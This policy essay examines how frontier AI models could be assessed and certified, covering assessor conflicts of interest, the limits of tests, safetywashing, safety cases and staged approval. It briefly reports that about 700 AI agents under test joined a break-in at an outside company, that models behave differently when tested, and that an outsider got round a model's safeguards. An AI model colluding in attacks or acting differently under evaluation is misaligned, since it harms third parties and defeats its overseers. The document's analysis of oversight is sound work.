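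Anthropic says it had taken part in testing and believed it had passed, so the Cato Institute goes too far when it says the Fable episode shows that companies will probably face retaliation if they refuse the tests. The episode is better evidence that passing gave a company little protection.

Cato wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks and limits what officials can do, while De Mooy wants published thresholds, deadlines and appeals. They disagree about how much the government should review, but either proposal would produce decisions outsiders could check.

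### The dispute over assessors' independence

Assessors such as METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, face accusations of being too close to the AI companies, which would make them lenient, and too close to effective altruism, which might make them alarmist. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible, and many of them regard advanced AI as a grave danger.

Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too closely tied to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR. Critics have also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism.

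METR replies that it takes no funding from frontier developers, and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had finished. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small, and that people who have built frontier models are well placed to evaluate them. Their experience is relevant, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Requiring investigators to disclose such ties and withdraw from cases involving a spouse's organisation would impose little burden, even in a small field.

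The ties to effective altruism call for a different response. Believing that AI is dangerous isn't a financial interest, and many people become safety inspectors because they worry about accidents. The belief would be a problem if it led assessors to exaggerate, which could be checked by having someone with other views repeat their tests. METR published a report finding that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined the Hugging Face break-in, which is some evidence against leniency. The report can't settle the accusation of exaggeration, because an alarmist would also have published that finding.

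Replacing these assessors wouldn't remove conflicts of interest. Accounting and security firms have fewer ties to the AI world but want repeat business from the companies they audit. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers test one another's models. Rivals have the skill and a strong motive to look hard for faults, but they would also gain from failing a good product, so they would be more useful for finding faults that a neutral body could then confirm.

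METR refuses the companies' money, which removes the most obvious pressure on an assessor. But unless a law requires otherwise, the companies still decide which assessors get access and on what terms, so an assessor that needs access has a reason to avoid offending them.

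## Whether current tests can support a certificate for a frontier model

Even an assessor with no conflicts of interest can certify only what tests can show. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) sets out the conditions that let drug regulators make a meaningful decision before a product goes on sale, and considers how well frontier AI meets them. It concludes that the conditions might not exist yet but could develop, as they did for medicines over most of a century.

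| Condition | How drugs meet it | The difficulty with frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable product | A molecule stays the same | Updates and new tools change what a model can do |
| Identifiable firm | One company submits the application | Other companies build products on the model |
| Measurable risks | Regulators know the common harms and see large trials | Some of the worst possible harms have never happened |
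| Observable testing | The regulator sees trials at about the same time as the firm | A developer can test in private |
| Observable development | Doctors, insurers and police make secret sales difficult | A company can train a model without announcing it |

### What exactly an agency would certify

A drug contains the same molecule in every batch, but a frontier model may be updated several times within months, and its customers may train it further or connect it to a web browser. Carpenter and Ezell point out that such changes can alter a model's risks, which makes it hard to say when it has become a new product that needs a new approval. The changes also make it harder to learn from experience. The FDA can combine reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same drug, but reports about one model in ten different products may not be comparable.

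This condition is no easier to meet than it was in 2024. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, a fathomai newsletter that favours outside verification, reports that a playbook OpenAI published in May 2026 stresses that a model's abilities depend on the system around it. That system includes its tools, its memory and how much computing the tester pays for.

The computing budget alone can determine a test's result. Suppose a model completes some dangerous task in 1 attempt out of 50. Testers who try 10 times have an 18% chance of seeing it succeed. An attacker who makes 200 attempts, and can recognise a success, has a 98% chance of getting one.

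A certificate has to name the model's version, tools, limits and safeguards. With 3 versions, 4 sets of tools and 5 levels of safeguards, there are 60 combinations, and each could need its own certificate. An assessor could test the most powerful version and tools with the weakest safeguards and apply a good result to the other combinations, but only after checking that they are less dangerous.

It has become easier to identify the responsible firms. In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell thought that outsiders knew far less about the AI industry than about banks or drug companies, partly because nobody regulated it. Regulated firms usually have compliance departments, which produce records and give the regulator a contact. Illinois and the EU now impose duties on frontier developers, and six companies have promised to set up internal safety teams. Companies that build products on someone else's model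 are still a problem, because they often lack the information to test it properly. And once a developer has released an open-weight model, no single firm controls it.

### What success and failure in a test mean

If a model succeeds at a dangerous task, it has the ability, assuming the testers scored the attempt correctly. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time.

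Let *e* be the chance that the testers would find a dangerous ability if the model had it. A model without the ability can't display it, so it always passes. The diagnostic value of a pass is then:

1 ÷ (1 − *e*)

Suppose that people were evenly divided before the test on whether a new model had the ability:

| Chance of finding a real ability (*e*) | Diagnostic value of a pass | Confidence that the model lacks the ability |
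|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 67% |
| 80% | 5 | 83% |
| 95% | 20 | 95% |

Reports of AI tests seldom give a figure for *e*, which is hard to estimate. An agency could start by giving assessors a set of models whose abilities it already knew, without telling them which were dangerous, and counting how many of the dangerous ones they caught. This would work only for kinds of danger the agency had already found by other means. A second team with different methods would also help. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, lists this among the uses of outside assessors.

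Carpenter and Ezell warned that models might behave better in tests than in use. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko (2026) reports a recent finding that frontier models behave slightly differently depending on who appears to be talking to them.

### Capabilities, safeguards and use

Developers usually test what a model can do before they test whether their safeguards stop people from misusing it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers add extra protections to a model that crosses a capability threshold, then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The two kinds of test support different claims, because a model that lacks a dangerous ability can't be misused for it even if every safeguard fails, while the safety of a model that has the ability depends on its safeguards.

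Results for safeguards also go out of date faster. Suppose testers make 3,000 attempts to get round a model's safeguards and all of them fail. By the calculation used for driverless miles, the true success rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, which still allows up to 1,000 successes in a million attempts. That estimate applies only to attempts like theirs, and attackers invent new methods and share the ones that work. Anthropic's Fable 5 had reportedly passed government tests before an outsider found a way round its safeguards.

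Evidence from use consists of incident reports, records of misuse and whatever else people learn after release. It is the only direct evidence of how often harm occurs, but it arrives after the harm, and some misuse leaves no trace a developer could notice. Someone also has to collect it. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the makers had completed 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised.

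### The dangers that nobody lists

Drug regulators know that medicines often damage the liver, so they check for liver damage, and large trials show how often it occurs. Carpenter and Ezell judge that the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk is perhaps the greatest obstacle to approving AI models in the same way. They compare the usual method, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, with financial stress tests. Regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis, but never modelled a severe enough fall in house prices. AI testers can likewise miss a danger that nobody has thought of.

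The Hugging Face break-in has since shown that models under test could work together to attack an outside company, so assessors can now look for that. But one incident is very little evidence of how often such incidents will happen, and learning from accidents is a poor way to handle a danger that could kill a great many people the first time.

The tests remain unreliable. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to. It also finds little agreement on the key risks.

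### Safety scores that rise with ability

A test can also measure the wrong thing precisely. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that models' scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed their general capability, measured by combining each model's results on ordinary capability tests into one score. A company could therefore make its model more capable and advertise the resulting rise in its "safety" score as progress on safety.

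Suppose a new model scores 85 on a safety benchmark and its predecessor scored 70. If models as capable as the new one typically score 84, the company's work on safety probably accounts for about 1 of the 15 points.

Such benchmarks still have some value, because users are better off if a model gives fewer false answers, even when the reason is that it knows more. But capability can also make a model more dangerous, so a score that mostly measures capability can rise while the worst risks get worse. Tests of dangerous abilities avoid this problem, because a more capable model tends to get a more worrying result on them.

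The models in that study are now very old by the field's standards, so its correlations may not hold for current benchmarks. The check it used is still a good one. Anyone who puts a safety score on a certificate should first test whether the score distinguishes between equally capable models.

### What outsiders can see

In 2024 an executive order required American developers of the largest models to report certain test results to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In other ways, outsiders can see more testing now than they could then, because the government reviews some models before release and a few outside assessors work inside the companies. But these American arrangements are mostly voluntary. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on the companies'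 own tests or on assessors the companies select. That is an overstatement, given the government's reviews, but the public learns almost nothing from those reviews.

An assessor who has access may still miss what matters. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing, and that auditors mainly need to talk to people. An outsider at Boeing would have learned of the ten-second simulator test sooner by asking the right test pilot than by searching the files.

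*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to bring in several organisations and let them say where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff. That would be valuable for certification, since a single verdict can hide that one of three assessors would have refused the certificate.

Unannounced development is still difficult to detect. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power, so Carpenter and Ezell suggest that the owners of large data centres could notice it. This works less well as developers learn to do more with less computation, and it doesn't help when the data centre is in a country that won't cooperate. As a more encouraging precedent, Carpenter and Ezell note that European drug regulators were once more lenient than the FDA, which might have started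 a race to the bottom, but later moved towards the American standard.

### Safety cases

Even if tests can't establish that a model is safe in general, a developer can still use them in a safety case, which is an argument that a system is safe for a particular use. NHTSA's abandoned programme would have required driverless-car companies to make this kind of argument.

The claim might be that people who use a model through its maker's website can't get significant help in attacking computer networks. The maker could use capability tests to argue that the model lacks the skill. It could also use safeguard tests to argue that its safeguards would stop people from using the skill. Both arguments assume that nobody steals the model and runs it elsewhere, so the case also needs evidence about security.

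A case with many necessary parts is weaker than it sounds. If it depends on four independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is only 81%. Separate arguments for the same conclusion strengthen a case much more. If there is a 10% chance that the model has the skill after all, and an independent 10% chance that the safeguards would fail, the chance of both is 1%. But the two risks may be linked, as the failures of MCAS and its human backup were. A developer that underestimates its model may also give it weak safeguards. If the safeguards would fail half the time when the model does have the skill, the chance of both is 5%.

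The main advantage of a safety case over a pass-or-fail label is that readers can find an assumption they doubt and see what depends on it. In a proper safety case for MCAS, the FAA's engineers would have found the claim that pilots respond within four seconds, and could have asked how Boeing knew. But the maker writes the case and wants it accepted, and Boeing could have left out the pilot who took more than ten seconds. Somebody independent has to look for evidence that isn't in the document. Most people would never read a safety case, so they would still need a label, and its content would still matter.

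### Approval in stages

The most detailed plan for approving frontier models is *Certified Safe* (2024), which adapts the FAA's process for aircraft. A new federal agency would have to agree before a model could move to the next stage:

1. The company reports how much computation it plans to use. Only models above a threshold, initially 10²⁶ operations, go through the remaining stages.
2. Before training, the company describes the model, its safety measures and the security of its data centres. It also predicts how capable the model will be at several points during training.
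3. During training, the company tests the model and the agency compares the results with those predictions. The agency also writes a list of requirements for release, and the company plans a test for each one.
4. After training, the company runs the tests and the agency checks the results. If they are good enough, the agency issues a deployment card that states how the company may use or sell the model.
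5. After release, the company maintains the required safety and security measures, and the agency can order a recall.

The early stages are the best part of the plan, because the theft of a model, or a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, can happen well before release. The predictions are useful too. If a model is already the best in the world a third of the way through training, and its maker didn't predict it, the agency has good reason to pause and find out why. But a company could protect itself by predicting a very wide range, and *Certified Safe* would allow wide ranges for especially novel models, whose surprises matter most.

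The list of requirements is harder to get right. FAA rules can be very exact. An airliner's emergency lights, for example, must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. *Certified Safe* calls for AI requirements that are specific, testable and together sufficient to show that a model is ready for release, but it doesn't list them. It acknowledges that very specific requirements can miss important dangers and create "an illusion of safety assurance".

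A long list also needs extremely accurate tests. Suppose there are 20 requirements, and each test passes 95% of the models that meet its requirement and 10% of those that don't. Each test is then as accurate as the strict certifier in the first section. But if the tests' errors are independent, a model that meets all 20 requirements has only a 36% chance of passing every test. To raise that chance to 95%, each test would have to pass about 99.7% of the models that meet its requirement. Retesting would let many of the good models pass, but it would also give the bad ones more chances. Even perfectly accurate tests would miss a danger that isn't on the list.

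*Certified Safe* cites US airlines' excellent safety record to support its choice of the FAA. If Downer is right, that record depends on new airliners closely resembling old ones, whereas new frontier models may differ from their predecessors in ways nobody predicted. The computation threshold has the weakness De Mooy warned about, and the proposal contains a good example of it. A model from late 2023 with 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) beat the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion.

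The plan also certifies only the model, not the products that other companies build on it. The deployment card would help by limiting how the developer could release the model, but it wouldn't show whether the model was still safe after a customer gave it new tools.

### A certificate that states its limits

CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessment could overlook the most consequential risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. One of its examples is a 2021 New York City law that required employers to have AI hiring tools audited. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

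A narrow assessment can still be useful if everyone knows how narrow it is. Here is a certificate for an invented model, with invented results:

| Item | Wording |
|---|---|
| Product | Model X, version 4.1, on the maker's website, with web search and the maker's standard safeguards |
| Finding | We found no case in which the model gave significant help in attacking a computer network |
| Evidence | Two teams each spent 300 hours. The model completed 3 of 40 test tasks without its safeguards and none of the 40 with them |
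| Not tested | Help with biological or chemical weapons, languages other than English, use with other tools, and theft of the model |
| Disagreement | One team thought that 40 tasks were too few |
| Payment | The maker paid a fixed fee in advance and did not choose the teams |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, or earlier if the maker changes the model, its tools or its safeguards |
| Meaning | This certificate does not say that the model is safe for other uses or from other dangers |

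An expert can use the numbers to check the finding. If the 40 tasks were typical, a model that succeeded at none of them could still have a true success rate of about 7%, so the team that wanted more tasks had good reason. The result without safeguards also shows the model has some of the dangerous skill, which a plain "pass" would have hidden.

The expiry rule matters because the risk from small changes accumulates. If each monthly update had a 3% chance of undoing something the certificate relied on, the chance that at least one had done so would be 9% after three months and 31% after a year. But if every change voided the certificate, companies might put off urgent security fixes. A sensible compromise would be a short retest for minor updates and a full one for new abilities, new tools or weaker safeguards.

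Current tests could support a certificate for a specific tested use if the assessors were competent and had enough access, but not one that just said "safe". Most people would see only a mark on a website, however, and an experiment with security labels for connected devices suggests that they might assume the model has protections that the certificate never mentions. The mark should therefore state the tested use and the most serious untested danger. Few companies would volunteer to display that while competitors could show a plain tick, so a regulator would probably have to require it of all of them.
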